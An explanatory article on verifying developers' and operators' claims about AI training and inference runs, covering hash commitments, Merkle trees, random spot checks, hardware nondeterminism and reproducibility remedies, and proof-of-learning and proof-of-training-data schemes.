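# Checking that claimed AI training and inference runs happened as reported

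## What a claim about an AI run says and what checking it means

Verification of AI computations means checking what developers and operators claim about the work their machines have done, such as which data went into a model, how much computing its training took, or which model answered a request. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" more broadly, for any checking, by the developer or an outsider, of claims about how an AI system came about, what it does and how safe it is. Verifying computations matters to regulators who set rules on computing power and to customers who might be getting a different model from the one they pay for. Regulators and customers can't check these claims just by looking at the model or its replies, because a trained model is a file of numbers, a reply is a string of text, and neither includes a record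 of how it was produced.

### Two claims

The paper *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a typical claim about a training run. It reports training a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) on 500 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The run took 254,313 steps on 160 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at about 0.56 seconds a step. That comes to about 40 hours, or 6,300 GPU-hours. A full claim also gives the settings. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists them in a table, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights to reduce errors), the size of the adjustments over the course of the run, about 2.1 million tokens per step, and a 16-bit number format called bfloat16.

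A developer who publishes such figures claims that the run used this data and no other, followed these settings, and consumed this much computing. The computing figure is the easiest to test for plausibility. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation that training takes about 6 × N × T arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. For 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, that gives 9 × 10^21. The paper with the 3-billion-parameter run also reports that each GPU sustained about 415 trillion operations a second, which over 160 GPUs and 254,313 steps makes about 9.5 × 10^21. The two totals agree to within roughly 5 percent. This check can expose careless mistakes but does little against a careful lie, since anyone can work backwards from the formula to produce figures that agree. It also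 doesn't show which 500 billion tokens the developer used.

The second, much shorter claim comes from an API operator, which runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it over the internet. OpenAI's *chat streaming* documentation lists a field called "model" in each reply and describes it as "The model used for the chat completion". The field holds a name, but a customer will usually take that name to imply particular weights, numbers stored at a particular precision, and the sampling settings that the customer asked for. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that the tokens of a reply do not identify the computation behind them, and that an operator might have used other weights, lower precision or fewer operations. Serving a different, smaller or more compressed model than the one named is known as model substitution. Operators have a motive to do this because smaller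 models cost less to run.

### How a training run and a reply come about

Training starts from random weights. A seed, a short number fed to the random-number generator, makes that random start repeatable. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the model's prediction for every next token, and measures the error. It then computes the gradient, which is how the error would change with a small change in each weight. The optimizer uses the gradient and running averages from earlier steps, called the optimizer state, to shift the weights in a direction meant to reduce the error. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a single step as a function that takes the current weights, the current optimizer state and the next batch, and returns the new weights and the new state.

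Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so nobody can compute step 200,000 without the steps before it. But someone with a checkpoint from step 200,000 (a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state) can check part of the run by redoing the next hundred steps and comparing the result with what the developer reported. The two seldom match exactly, because chips round and order their sums differently, and getting the same bits twice (bitwise reproducibility) takes deliberate engineering. A run's code, settings, data order and checkpoints together make up its training transcript.

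A model also generates a reply by repeating a step, but its weights stay fixed. It uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which contains 128,256 tokens for the models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities, with a "temperature" setting that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats for the next one.

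The same weights can produce different replies to the same question, and two different models can produce the same reply. A customer can learn almost nothing from a one-word answer such as "Paris" about which model produced it. The numerical precision a model runs at affects its output, but the effect is only statistical. Lim and Yong converted a model to a simpler number format and compared it with the original at 334,705 positions in a standard test text. The two versions had the same most probable next token at about 85 percent of those positions. Once two versions pick different tokens, the rest of their texts usually differ too, because each token affects the next.

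### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party that claims to have done a computation, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows both terms from computer security. In that paper, the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a public body or a third party. The terms also apply when a suspicious customer, as verifier, checks the claims of an API operator, as prover.

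A check that catches sloppy record-keeping may fail against an adaptive prover, a dishonest prover who knows the checking procedure and plans around it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a similar prover, who would gain from breaking a rule on training but will do so only if it can still look compliant. Whether a check works also depends heavily on how much computing the prover is willing to use. Early schemes for checking training runs only had to resist a cheat who uses less computing than the original run, which is reasonable when the cheat is a thief claiming someone else's model. Shavit's prover is the real trainer, holds the true transcript, and might use twice the run's computing to hide what was in it.

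A check is complete if it accepts an honest prover's claim, and sound if it accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability. For claims about training data, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) requires the verifier to accept the true record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and to reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, with both δs far below one half. Liu and Sharma are stricter about honest records, which must always pass. They also prove an upper limit on the chance that a record with at least k invalid steps passes, which depends on k and on the settings of the check. *TensorCommitments* (2026) defines the same two properties for a single reply, with a prover who may have run an altered model.

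Noisy hardware forces a trade-off between the two properties. A verifier who re-runs a piece of work gets numbers close to the reported ones, but not identical, and has to decide how much difference to accept. A wide tolerance makes cheating easier to hide, while a narrow one produces false accusations. A customer who tests 10,000 honest replies with a check that wrongly rejects 1 percent of them will accuse the operator about 100 times.

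The evidence for soundness also varies in strength. Some protocols have a mathematical proof of the stated probability, usually on the assumption that certain cryptographic problems are hard, while others have only experimental support. Choi and colleagues state that their methods are not provably robust, though the methods caught every attack then known from research on the related problem of proving who trained a model. A verifier who relies on experimental evidence is assuming that the prover has not found a new attack.

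### Correct declarations and undeclared runs

A developer could declare ten training runs, have a verifier confirm all ten, and still have done an eleventh. Baker and colleagues want a verifier to establish that declarations are both correct and complete, meaning that nothing is missing. Since "completeness" already has a technical sense, "coverage" is a better word for whether the declared runs are all the runs that took place.

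*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 64 training runs that together took about 1.2 million GPU-hours. It adds that developing the methods took roughly another million, which the total leaves out. Without this disclosure, a verifier could have confirmed all 64 runs and still missed about 45 percent of the computing.

Better checks on declared runs would not reveal undeclared ones, because a verifier re-runs a declared run from its transcript, which holds no trace of any other run. Shavit suggests that responsible companies publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but notes that this would not prove they had trained nothing else. Examining public products is not enough either, because it reveals nothing about models that a company or state uses only internally, as Baker and colleagues note.

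Checking coverage therefore requires counting something independent of the declarations. Baker and colleagues favour counting AI chips and the computation they could have done, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track. If the declared work adds up to what the chips in a data centre could have done, they had little capacity left for undeclared work, but showing that it adds up is a separate technical problem.

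They also conclude that a system of checks is about as good as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will go wherever detection is least likely. If a regulator catches 99 percent of false declarations but only 10 percent of undeclared runs, a cheat will leave the run undeclared and face a 10 percent chance of being caught. This applies to broad claims, such as "we trained nothing above the limit". A customer who wants to know which model wrote a particular reply doesn't need coverage.

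### Commitments and Merkle trees

Many checks depend on stopping the prover from changing its story halfway through. The basic tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length; for SHA-256, a common choice, the value is 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A prover who publishes the hash of a file has therefore fixed its contents without showing them. A short published value of this kind is a commitment. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI services, the provider publishes such a commitment to the full-precision model it claims to serve, and the weights stay secret. (For data that an outsider might guess, a short reply for example, the prover mixes in a random value before hashing.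 Otherwise the outsider could hash guesses until one matched.)

Checking any part of the file against a single hash requires the whole file. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. For example, a tree could cover four checkpoints, W1 to W4, using a hash function H.

```
                 R = H(e, f)
               /             \
       e = H(a, b)         f = H(c, d)
        /      \            /      \
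 a = H(W1)  b = H(W2)  c = H(W3)  d = H(W4)
```

The prover hashes each checkpoint, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, the root R, and publishes only R. When the verifier later asks for W3, the prover sends it with two hashes, d and e. The verifier computes c from W3, f from c and d, and the root from e and f, then compares that root with the published R. If they match, this is the W3 the prover committed to. The verifier doesn't need the other three checkpoints. Each doubling of the number of leaves adds only one hash to the answer, so with about a million leaves the prover sends 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, plus the requested piece.

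According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), commitments in general are useful because the prover can no longer change the data but can still open it at chosen positions. The leaves can hold any data. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to every intermediate value the network computed for a reply. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), each position in the reply has its own leaf, and the operator sends the 32-byte root with the text.

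A commitment does not show that the data is real, because a prover can commit to four invented checkpoints and the tree will still verify. Lim and Yong also note that a commitment ties the operator to particular weights, not to a product name, so someone still has to establish that those weights are the advertised model.

The developer must commit to its results before the verifier chooses which ones to check. Suppose a developer claims 254,313 training steps but carried out only a fraction of them. If the verifier first announces that it will inspect steps 1,000 to 1,300, the developer needs to get only those steps right. If the developer must first commit to every checkpoint, it can no longer change the false parts and can only hope that the verifier doesn't choose them. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses this order in a network of machines that serve models, drawing the positions to audit only after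 every commitment is in. A prover who can predict or influence the choice can still escape inspection, so Lim and Yong have the verifier supply the randomness, or take it from a public source, after recording exactly one commitment for each job.

### Spot checks

Re-running everything would be the simplest check, but Choi and colleagues reject it because a government that did so routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. The verifier can instead do a spot check, inspecting randomly chosen pieces of the computation after the prover has committed to all of it.

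Let f be the fraction of pieces that are false and k the number of pieces the verifier picks. One pick lands on a good piece with probability 1 − f, so all k picks land on good pieces with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1 percent and k = 300, (0.99)^300 is about 0.049, so the verifier catches the prover about 95 percent of the time. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese et al., applies the same reasoning to checking that a storage company still holds a customer's file, and shows that 460 picks detect 1 percent corruption with a probability above 99 percent. The formula does not include the total number of pieces, so 300 picks are enough for a run of 254,313 steps, where they amount to about 0.12 percent of the work, and for a run ten times as long.

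The result assumes that the prover cannot predict the picks and that the picks are independent of each other. If the verifier never picks the same piece twice, the chance of detection is slightly higher than the formula gives. The result also assumes that inspection always recognises a false piece. If it does so only half the time, the effective f falls to 0.5 percent, and 300 picks catch the prover about 78 percent of the time. Finally, a prover who refuses to open a chosen piece must count as caught. Shavit would treat refusal as an indication of guilt, as financial auditors do.

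Sampling works least well when little is false. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the verifier needs roughly 3/f picks, where f is the fraction that is false, so it needs 3,000 when one piece in a thousand is false. With a single false step among 254,313, 300 picks would find it about once in 850 attempts. For storage, Ateniese and colleagues avoid this problem by adding redundant data, so that minor damage no longer loses anything. Training has no such remedy, and Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few data points. Baker and colleagues similarly think a verifier could enforce a rule on 90 percent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of it.

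When each check takes a lot of computing, a verifier may check only a small part of a run. In a test on a model with 70 billion parameters, Lim and Yong split the computation of a reply into 163 chunks, always checked the first and last, and picked three of the other 161 at random. If exactly one of those 161 is false, a single audit of one reply has a 3/161, or 1.9 percent, chance of catching it. If the operator kept cheating in the same way, it would take 37 independent audits to reach an even chance of detection and 160 to reach 95 percent. Cryptographic proofs such as zkSNARKs, which are short proofs of a correct computation that can keep the weights secret, avoid this weakness but require more computing. They encode the whole computation so that a single false step shows up almost wherever the verifier looks.

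### What the verifier has to work with

Everything so far assumes that the verifier has something to compare the claim against. Liu and Sharma distinguish three kinds of access. In open training, the developer discloses the data, procedure and weights. With open weights, the public gets the finished model but not the training data. With API access, outsiders can only send prompts and read replies. A thorough check may still be possible when the developer keeps the data secret. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would receive only hashes of the transcript, and the data itself would go into a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

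| Verifier | What it holds | Checks open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model's API | Prompts, the text of replies, the model's name | Statistical tests on replies; a cryptographic proof, if the operator supplies one |
| Customer of a company that hosts an open-weight model | The same, plus the weights and sometimes the sampling seed | Recomputing replies on its own hardware |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | The final weights | Comparison with other models to trace its origin; no re-running of the training |
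| Auditor with the training transcript | Data, settings, seeds and checkpoints | Re-running randomly chosen stretches of training |
| Treaty inspector | Hashes of transcripts, records from chips, access to a trusted cluster | Re-running stretches inside the cluster; comparing declared work with what the chips could have done |

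## Making a run repeatable on different hardware

An honest re-run rarely gives exactly the prover's numbers, so a verifier who holds only a hash commitment to a checkpoint can't tell a rounding difference from a different model. Researchers have published three remedies: both sides can add numbers in the same order, the prover can record how it rounded, or the verifier can accept results that are close enough.

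### Why the numbers differ

Chips store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest after every operation. If a chip keeps three significant digits, the total it gets for 100, 0.4 and 0.4 depends on which two it adds first.

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4:   100.4 rounds to 100,  then 100.4 rounds to 100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4):   0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8,      then 100.8 rounds to 101
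```

Real formats keep more digits (about seven for FP32, the common 32-bit format), but the order of addition can still change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Each number in a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products. To save time, the software often splits that sum among the GPU's cores and then adds the partial totals. The split, and therefore the order of addition, depends on the chip, the version of the software library and the shape of the matrices.

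Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a GPU runs a trained model, cores finishing at different times mostly don't make the order of additions random, although many people assume they do. The order is random only when cores add to a shared total as they finish, an operation called an atomic add, and producing a reply normally involves none. On one GPU, 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication gave the same bits every time.

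The lab traces the variation to batch size instead. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the library splits the sums differently depending on how many there are, so a customer's reply can depend on how busy the server was. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the lab in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times to a large model with greedy decoding, produced 80 different replies.

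*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) ranks the causes of differences between runs by size. The number format of the weights mattered most, followed by the software for attention (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) and then the GPU type. Batch size and the way several GPUs share the work mattered less. Two GPUs of the same type at different cloud companies gave identical results, but switching between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

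In training, even a shared seed may not be enough to make a run repeatable. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that five GPU types produced the same random numbers from the same seed only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers at a time. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, is also more likely than the forward pass to use atomic adds. Small differences build up over the steps of a run.

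### Adding in the same order

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for settling disputes between computing providers, which only works if honest providers always get the same result. Its library of mathematical operations, RepOps, therefore fixes the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, each output is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute different outputs in parallel, in any order, but adds the products within each output one at a time in a fixed order. Every chip that follows the same rounding standard then gets the same bits.

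Fixing the order of operations reduces parallelism, so the run takes longer. In their introduction, Arun and colleagues report under 30 percent extra time for large matrices, but their detailed measurements are higher, at about 35 percent on an Nvidia T4 and 60 to 70 percent on an RTX 3090. For Llama-3.1-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the extra time on an A100 GPU was 58 percent for running the model and 67 percent for training it. On the smaller T4, it was 218 and 374 percent. The slowdown applies to the prover's whole run, even if the verifier re-checks only a thousandth of it, because nobody can repeat a stretch exactly unless the original run used the fixed order too.

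RepOps also supports only FP32 and a single GPU. Large developers usually train in 16-bit formats, and the 3-billion-parameter run described earlier used 160 GPUs. Arun and colleagues think the same principle would extend to many GPUs but leave that to future work.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, made the order of operations depend only on the shape of the matrices. The linear layers, which multiply by the model's weights, then gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the previous best method. The result covers inference but not training.

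### Recording how the prover rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let the two sides add numbers in different orders. Both sides compute in a more precise format than the model needs, 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and round each layer's output to 32 bits. The chips' results differ in the last few digits, so rounding should remove the differences.

Rounding results to a coarser number format usually removes the small differences between runs on different hardware, but not when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two numbers that the coarser format can hold. Srivastava and colleagues give an example of rounding from 32 bits to 16. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in one order gives about 23.3828144, while adding them in another order gives 23.3828125, which is exactly halfway between two 16-bit numbers. The first total rounds up to 23.390625 and the second rounds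 down to 23.375, which makes the gap between them about 8,000 times as wide.

The prover logs "up", "down" or "ignore" for each value it rounds. The verifier repeats the training on its own GPU and copies the prover's choice wherever its own rounding goes the other way. The prover records "ignore" for values far from the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers. For these values, the prover's result might be slightly below a 32-bit number and the verifier's slightly above it. Both would round to that number, one up and one down, so copying the direction would introduce an error.

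Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three GPUs: an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch on 50,000 small images and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. In every pairing, the two GPUs produced identical weights.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) |
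|---|---|---|
| Rounding log, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Prover's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

For GPT-2, the log is much smaller than the 2.78 GB it would take to save the model's weights at every step, which the earlier proof-of-learning scheme needs for its most thorough checks. But the log grows with the amount of data. The GPT-2 test processed 512 tokens a step, so each token added about 40 kilobytes. At that rate, 500 billion tokens would produce about 20 petabytes, and a larger model would need more. Almost all of that data would be unnecessary, since the verifier had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

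Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that differences between chips' results stay within the extra digits. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the log also gives a dishonest prover a little influence over the final weights, so a match supports the claim about data and settings but doesn't show that every rounding was honest. They think the influence is small. In their comparison, changing the GPU type moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, while shuffling the training data moved them by 133. They haven't adapted the method to training on many GPUs at once.

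### Accepting results that are close enough

A verifier can also leave the prover's software unchanged and accept results that fall within a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues, whose method checks replies from AI services, set the tolerance by running the claimed model honestly on trusted machines, scoring how much each result differs from a reference, and choosing a threshold that the honest runs rarely exceed.

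Accepting honest results from more kinds of chip can make cheating harder to catch. In a simple model, honest scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then wrongly flags 1 percent of honest results. If a prover's cheating adds 3 to the score, the verifier catches it about 75 percent of the time. If the verifier also has to accept honest results from other kinds of chip, and the standard deviation doubles to 2, keeping false alarms at 1 percent requires a threshold of 4.65. The verifier then catches the same cheating only about 20 percent of the time.

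Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba. When they accepted honest results from both A100 and H200 GPUs, their test still detected large changes but had trouble with a small one, a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Averaging over more tokens helps detect a change that affects every token, but it helps much less if the prover cheats on only a few.

Removing causes of noise one at a time does little to narrow the tolerance, because in a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B one small remaining difference can bring back most of the noise. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, made two runs of that model identical and then changed one number in the input to its first layer by the smallest possible amount. On the tokens that followed, the two runs' probabilities differed 69 to 91 percent as much as those of two ordinary, unmatched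 systems. In another test, they removed the effect of batch size and changed only the number of GPUs sharing each matrix, from four to two, which brought back 98 percent of the ordinary difference.

Cankaya's main objection to tolerances is that an adaptive prover can use the permitted difference to hide communication or extra computation. A result within tolerance therefore does not rule out small undeclared activity. Statistical tests can put an upper limit on how much a prover hides this way, but they can't bring it to zero.

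*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) presents HEAL, a method that reduces rounding noise well below the level that would change the most probable token. Different GPUs then produce the same text from slightly different numbers. A verifier can therefore compare replies generated with greedy decoding, but hashes of the model's internal values would still differ.

### How far exact repetition now reaches

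Since late 2025, exact repetition has spread from research libraries to the programs that companies use to serve and train models. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add numbers so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, with throughput reduced by about 61.5 percent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a widely used serving program, with a smaller reduction of 34.35 percent. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page lists the settings for repeating a reinforcement-learning run bit for bit, using a model with half a billion parameters as its example.

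Large models need many GPUs, and splitting a sum across a different number of them also changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) keeps the order fixed by adding partial totals in the same tree pattern however many GPUs share the matrix. Fixed patterns like this are slow, though. Zhu and colleagues found that making the generating and training programs add in the same order could reduce training throughput by up to 91 percent.

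Their own system, Unimatch, avoids most of that cost by removing the additions whose order matters. Where possible, it divides the work so that each GPU computes complete outputs, and no partial totals need adding. Elsewhere it converts numbers to integers before adding them, because integer addition gives the same total in any order. (In the example with 100, 0.4 and 0.4, a chip that counts in tenths adds 1,000, 4 and 4 and always gets 1,008.)

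Zhu and colleagues tested Unimatch on two mixture-of-experts models with about 30 billion parameters. These models process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and the GPUs must combine the experts' outputs. The generating and training programs split the work differently but still got identical probabilities, and each step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as usual. The guarantee covers only the forward pass. The gradients for attention still depend on how the GPUs divide a long text, so a verifier with a different layout could not count on reproducing the updated weights. Unimatch also runs on only one generation of Nvidia GPU.

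The largest published example of repeatable training is DeepSeek-V4, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the model's training software as deterministic from end to end, and Cankaya notes that DeepSeek reports little overhead. This shows that a leading developer can repeat its own work on its own machines, but not that an inspector could repeat it on different chips.

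Developers also want repeatable runs for their own purposes. In reinforcement learning, one program generates replies and another learns from them, and training can fail if the two compute different probabilities for the same reply. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, a model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3 to 2.2 percent during training with ordinary software but kept improving with Unimatch. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, uses bit-for-bit comparison to find bugs in production training runs. Repeating a run also requires the same data in the same order. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that supplies identical batches whatever the number of GPUs.

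Cankaya's approach requires no change to the prover's software. He found that ordinary vLLM repeats its results bit for bit if the verifier knows five things: the chip model, the exact weights, how the GPUs divide the work, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes often, and recording it takes one number per step. The results repeated exactly for several mixture-of-experts models with texts of about 120,000 tokens. Of the models he tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking did not repeat its results exactly, because the routine that unpacks its compressed weights uses atomic adds.

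The verifier may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding decision of several Nvidia chips. For one type of block in a 4-billion-parameter model, it exactly matched the output of four kinds of GPU. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values he compared. He estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could audit a random sample of a large service's traffic. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, and none of this work covers training.

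Cankaya also notes that ordinary, order-sensitive software can help expose false reports. Its rounding errors depend on the chip, the software and the batch size, so a prover who misreports one of these will usually produce the wrong bits. Software that gives the same answer for every batch size removes this check on batch size. A regulator who cares how many requests a server handled at once might therefore prefer order-sensitive software.

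### Which remedy fits which case

A fixed order and a rounding log both require the prover's cooperation from the first step, so a regulator who wants either must write it into the rules before the run starts. If a developer has already trained a model with ordinary software, the verifier can try to rebuild the same set-up from the developer's records, or accept results that match within a tolerance.

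If the verifier has the same chips and software versions as the prover, a record of the settings is usually enough to repeat a reply exactly, and it adds almost no overhead for the prover. For a training run, the developer must also have avoided atomic adds. If the verifier's chips are different, RepOps and rounding logs can give exact results for small models on single GPUs, but neither has been shown to work for a training run spread over hundreds of GPUs.

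The third consideration is how small a deviation the verifier needs to catch. A treaty inspector who suspects that a state is hiding small amounts of work needs exact repetition, because the state could hide that work within any tolerance. A customer who suspects that an operator is serving a heavily compressed model can accept a tolerance, because compression affects every reply and the evidence accumulates over many of them. The customer can seldom repeat a run exactly anyway, since operators rarely disclose which chips they use or how busy their servers are. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary wherever providers run different hardware and software.

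## Checking a training run by re-running parts of it

A verifier that can repeat a stretch of training, exactly or within a tolerance, can spot-check a whole run against a log the prover keeps during training. The published schemes differ in how the verifier picks the stretches, how much difference it accepts, and how hard it would be for a dishonest prover to fake the log.

### Proof-of-learning

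*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scheme that several later ones build on. The scheme was meant for two uses. The owner of a stolen model could use the log to show who trained it, and a company that spreads its training over other people's machines could check that those machines did the work.

The prover trains as usual and logs:

- the weights, saved every k steps
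- which data points went into each batch
- a hash of the data in each batch
- the settings, such as the optimizer and the size of the adjustments.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. A timestamp prevents a thief who copies the log from claiming to have published it first.

The verifier then works through four steps.

1. It checks the start of the run. A new model should begin with random weights, so a statistical test compares each layer's first weights with the distribution that the prover claims to have used. If the prover started from an existing model, it has to supply a log for that model too.
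2. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. In every epoch (one pass through the training data), it picks the Q intervals with the largest movement.
3. For each of these, it loads the checkpoint at the start, checks the data against the hashes, and trains for k steps on the logged batches.
4. It measures the distance between its own weights and the logged ones at the end of the interval. If the distance exceeds a threshold δ, it rejects the log.

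Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest weight changes because real training tends to move the weights in small steps, and they expected a forger's errors to show up in the large ones.

To choose δ, they trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on 50,000 small images each, for 200 epochs of 390 steps. They scaled errors so that the distance between two models trained separately from different random starts was 1. When they repeated the ResNet-20 run one step at a time, starting each step from the logged weights, the largest error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, the error was about 0.96, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as a separately trained model. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced this only to 0.57 and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The verifier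 therefore has to start each check from a logged checkpoint, and δ has to be above the error from an honest re-run of k steps and below 1.

Saving a checkpoint once per epoch, as many developers already do, kept the error well below 1, so the log need not take any extra storage. But the verifier has to re-run Q × k steps per epoch, where Q is the number of intervals it checks and k is the number of steps between checkpoints. If k is a whole epoch, checking even one interval per epoch means re-running all of the training. Saving a checkpoint every 12 steps cuts the re-run to about 3 percent of the training but requires about 32 times as many checkpoints.

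The same trade-off applies to language models. In the 3-billion-parameter run described earlier, a checkpoint with 16-bit weights and a 32-bit optimizer state would take up about 30 GB. Saving one every 100 steps would take about 76 TB of storage, and re-running 300 randomly chosen intervals would take about 750 GPU-hours, or 12 percent of the run. Saving a checkpoint every 10 steps would cut the re-running to about 1 percent of the run but increase storage to more than 750 TB.

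### What a passing log is worth

Jia and colleagues count a forgery as successful only if it passes the check and takes less computing than honest training. Their security argument assumes that no such forgery exists, which they stated as a conjecture without proof. They reasoned that a forger working backwards from the finished weights must do at least one training step's work to undo each step, and the shortcuts they tried produced logs that failed the check.

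Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that later work showed a dishonest prover can construct logs that pass the check with less computing than honest training takes. A passing log therefore doesn't prove that the prover did the training, and a company that pays for outsourced training can't treat one as proof that it got the computing it paid for. In a dispute over a stolen model, both sides might hold passing logs, and a court would need other evidence, such as which side published a commitment to the model first.

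Even if the conjecture holds, proof-of-learning would not suit a regulator who limits computing power. It aims to show that the prover did at least the work it claims, but enforcing a limit requires evidence that the prover did no more than that.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues want a check that also works against a developer who did train the model and is willing to use extra computation to hide what went into it.

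The prover hands over its training transcript, which must meet two requirements that Baker and colleagues also adopt for verifying treaties. It must be faithful, meaning that the declared work produces the claimed checkpoints. It must also be unique, meaning that the prover can't in practice find a second, false declaration that fits the same checkpoints.

For uniqueness, Choi and colleagues do not let the prover choose the starting weights or data order. The prover hashes every item of training data, joins the hashes with a 32-bit random number of its own, and hashes the result to get a seed. (The random number lets a developer run several experiments on the same data.) Public generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single character in one document changes the seed, which gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. A prover looking for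 a false dataset that fits its real checkpoints can then do little better than guess. The verifier needs only the hashes of the data to recompute the seed.

The check on faithfulness uses a side effect of training. A model does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training goes on. Choi and colleagues measure this for a data item d and a checkpoint W as

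M(d, W) = average error on held-out data − error on d.

The held-out data are the last items in the random order, and the prover must not train on them. In an honest run, M for a segment's data is highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after that segment. The verifier can look for this peak with a 1 percent sample of the data and a few neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints that the prover made up without training don't have this peak.

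The verifier can refine this test to estimate how much of the declared data the prover left out. It calculates how much M rose for each item over the segment and finds the level that 10 percent of held-out items fall below. Few items that the model trained on should fall below that level, but about 10 percent of skipped items should. If 4 percent of the sampled training items fall below it, the prover skipped at most 4/10, or 40 percent, of the segment. In tests where Choi and colleagues left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data, the estimate consistently separated these segments from honestly reported ones.

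A verifier can't use the memorization test to check for data it doesn't know about. To find undeclared data, it re-runs the segments where the weights moved unusually far, along with some random ones. In one test, Choi and colleagues added 5 percent undeclared computer code to a single segment of ordinary web text, and the re-run exposed it. Smaller additions can go undetected, so a pass doesn't rule out copyrighted text or a planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off).

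Most of the tests used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which Choi and colleagues trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, for which the developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. The memorization effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less.

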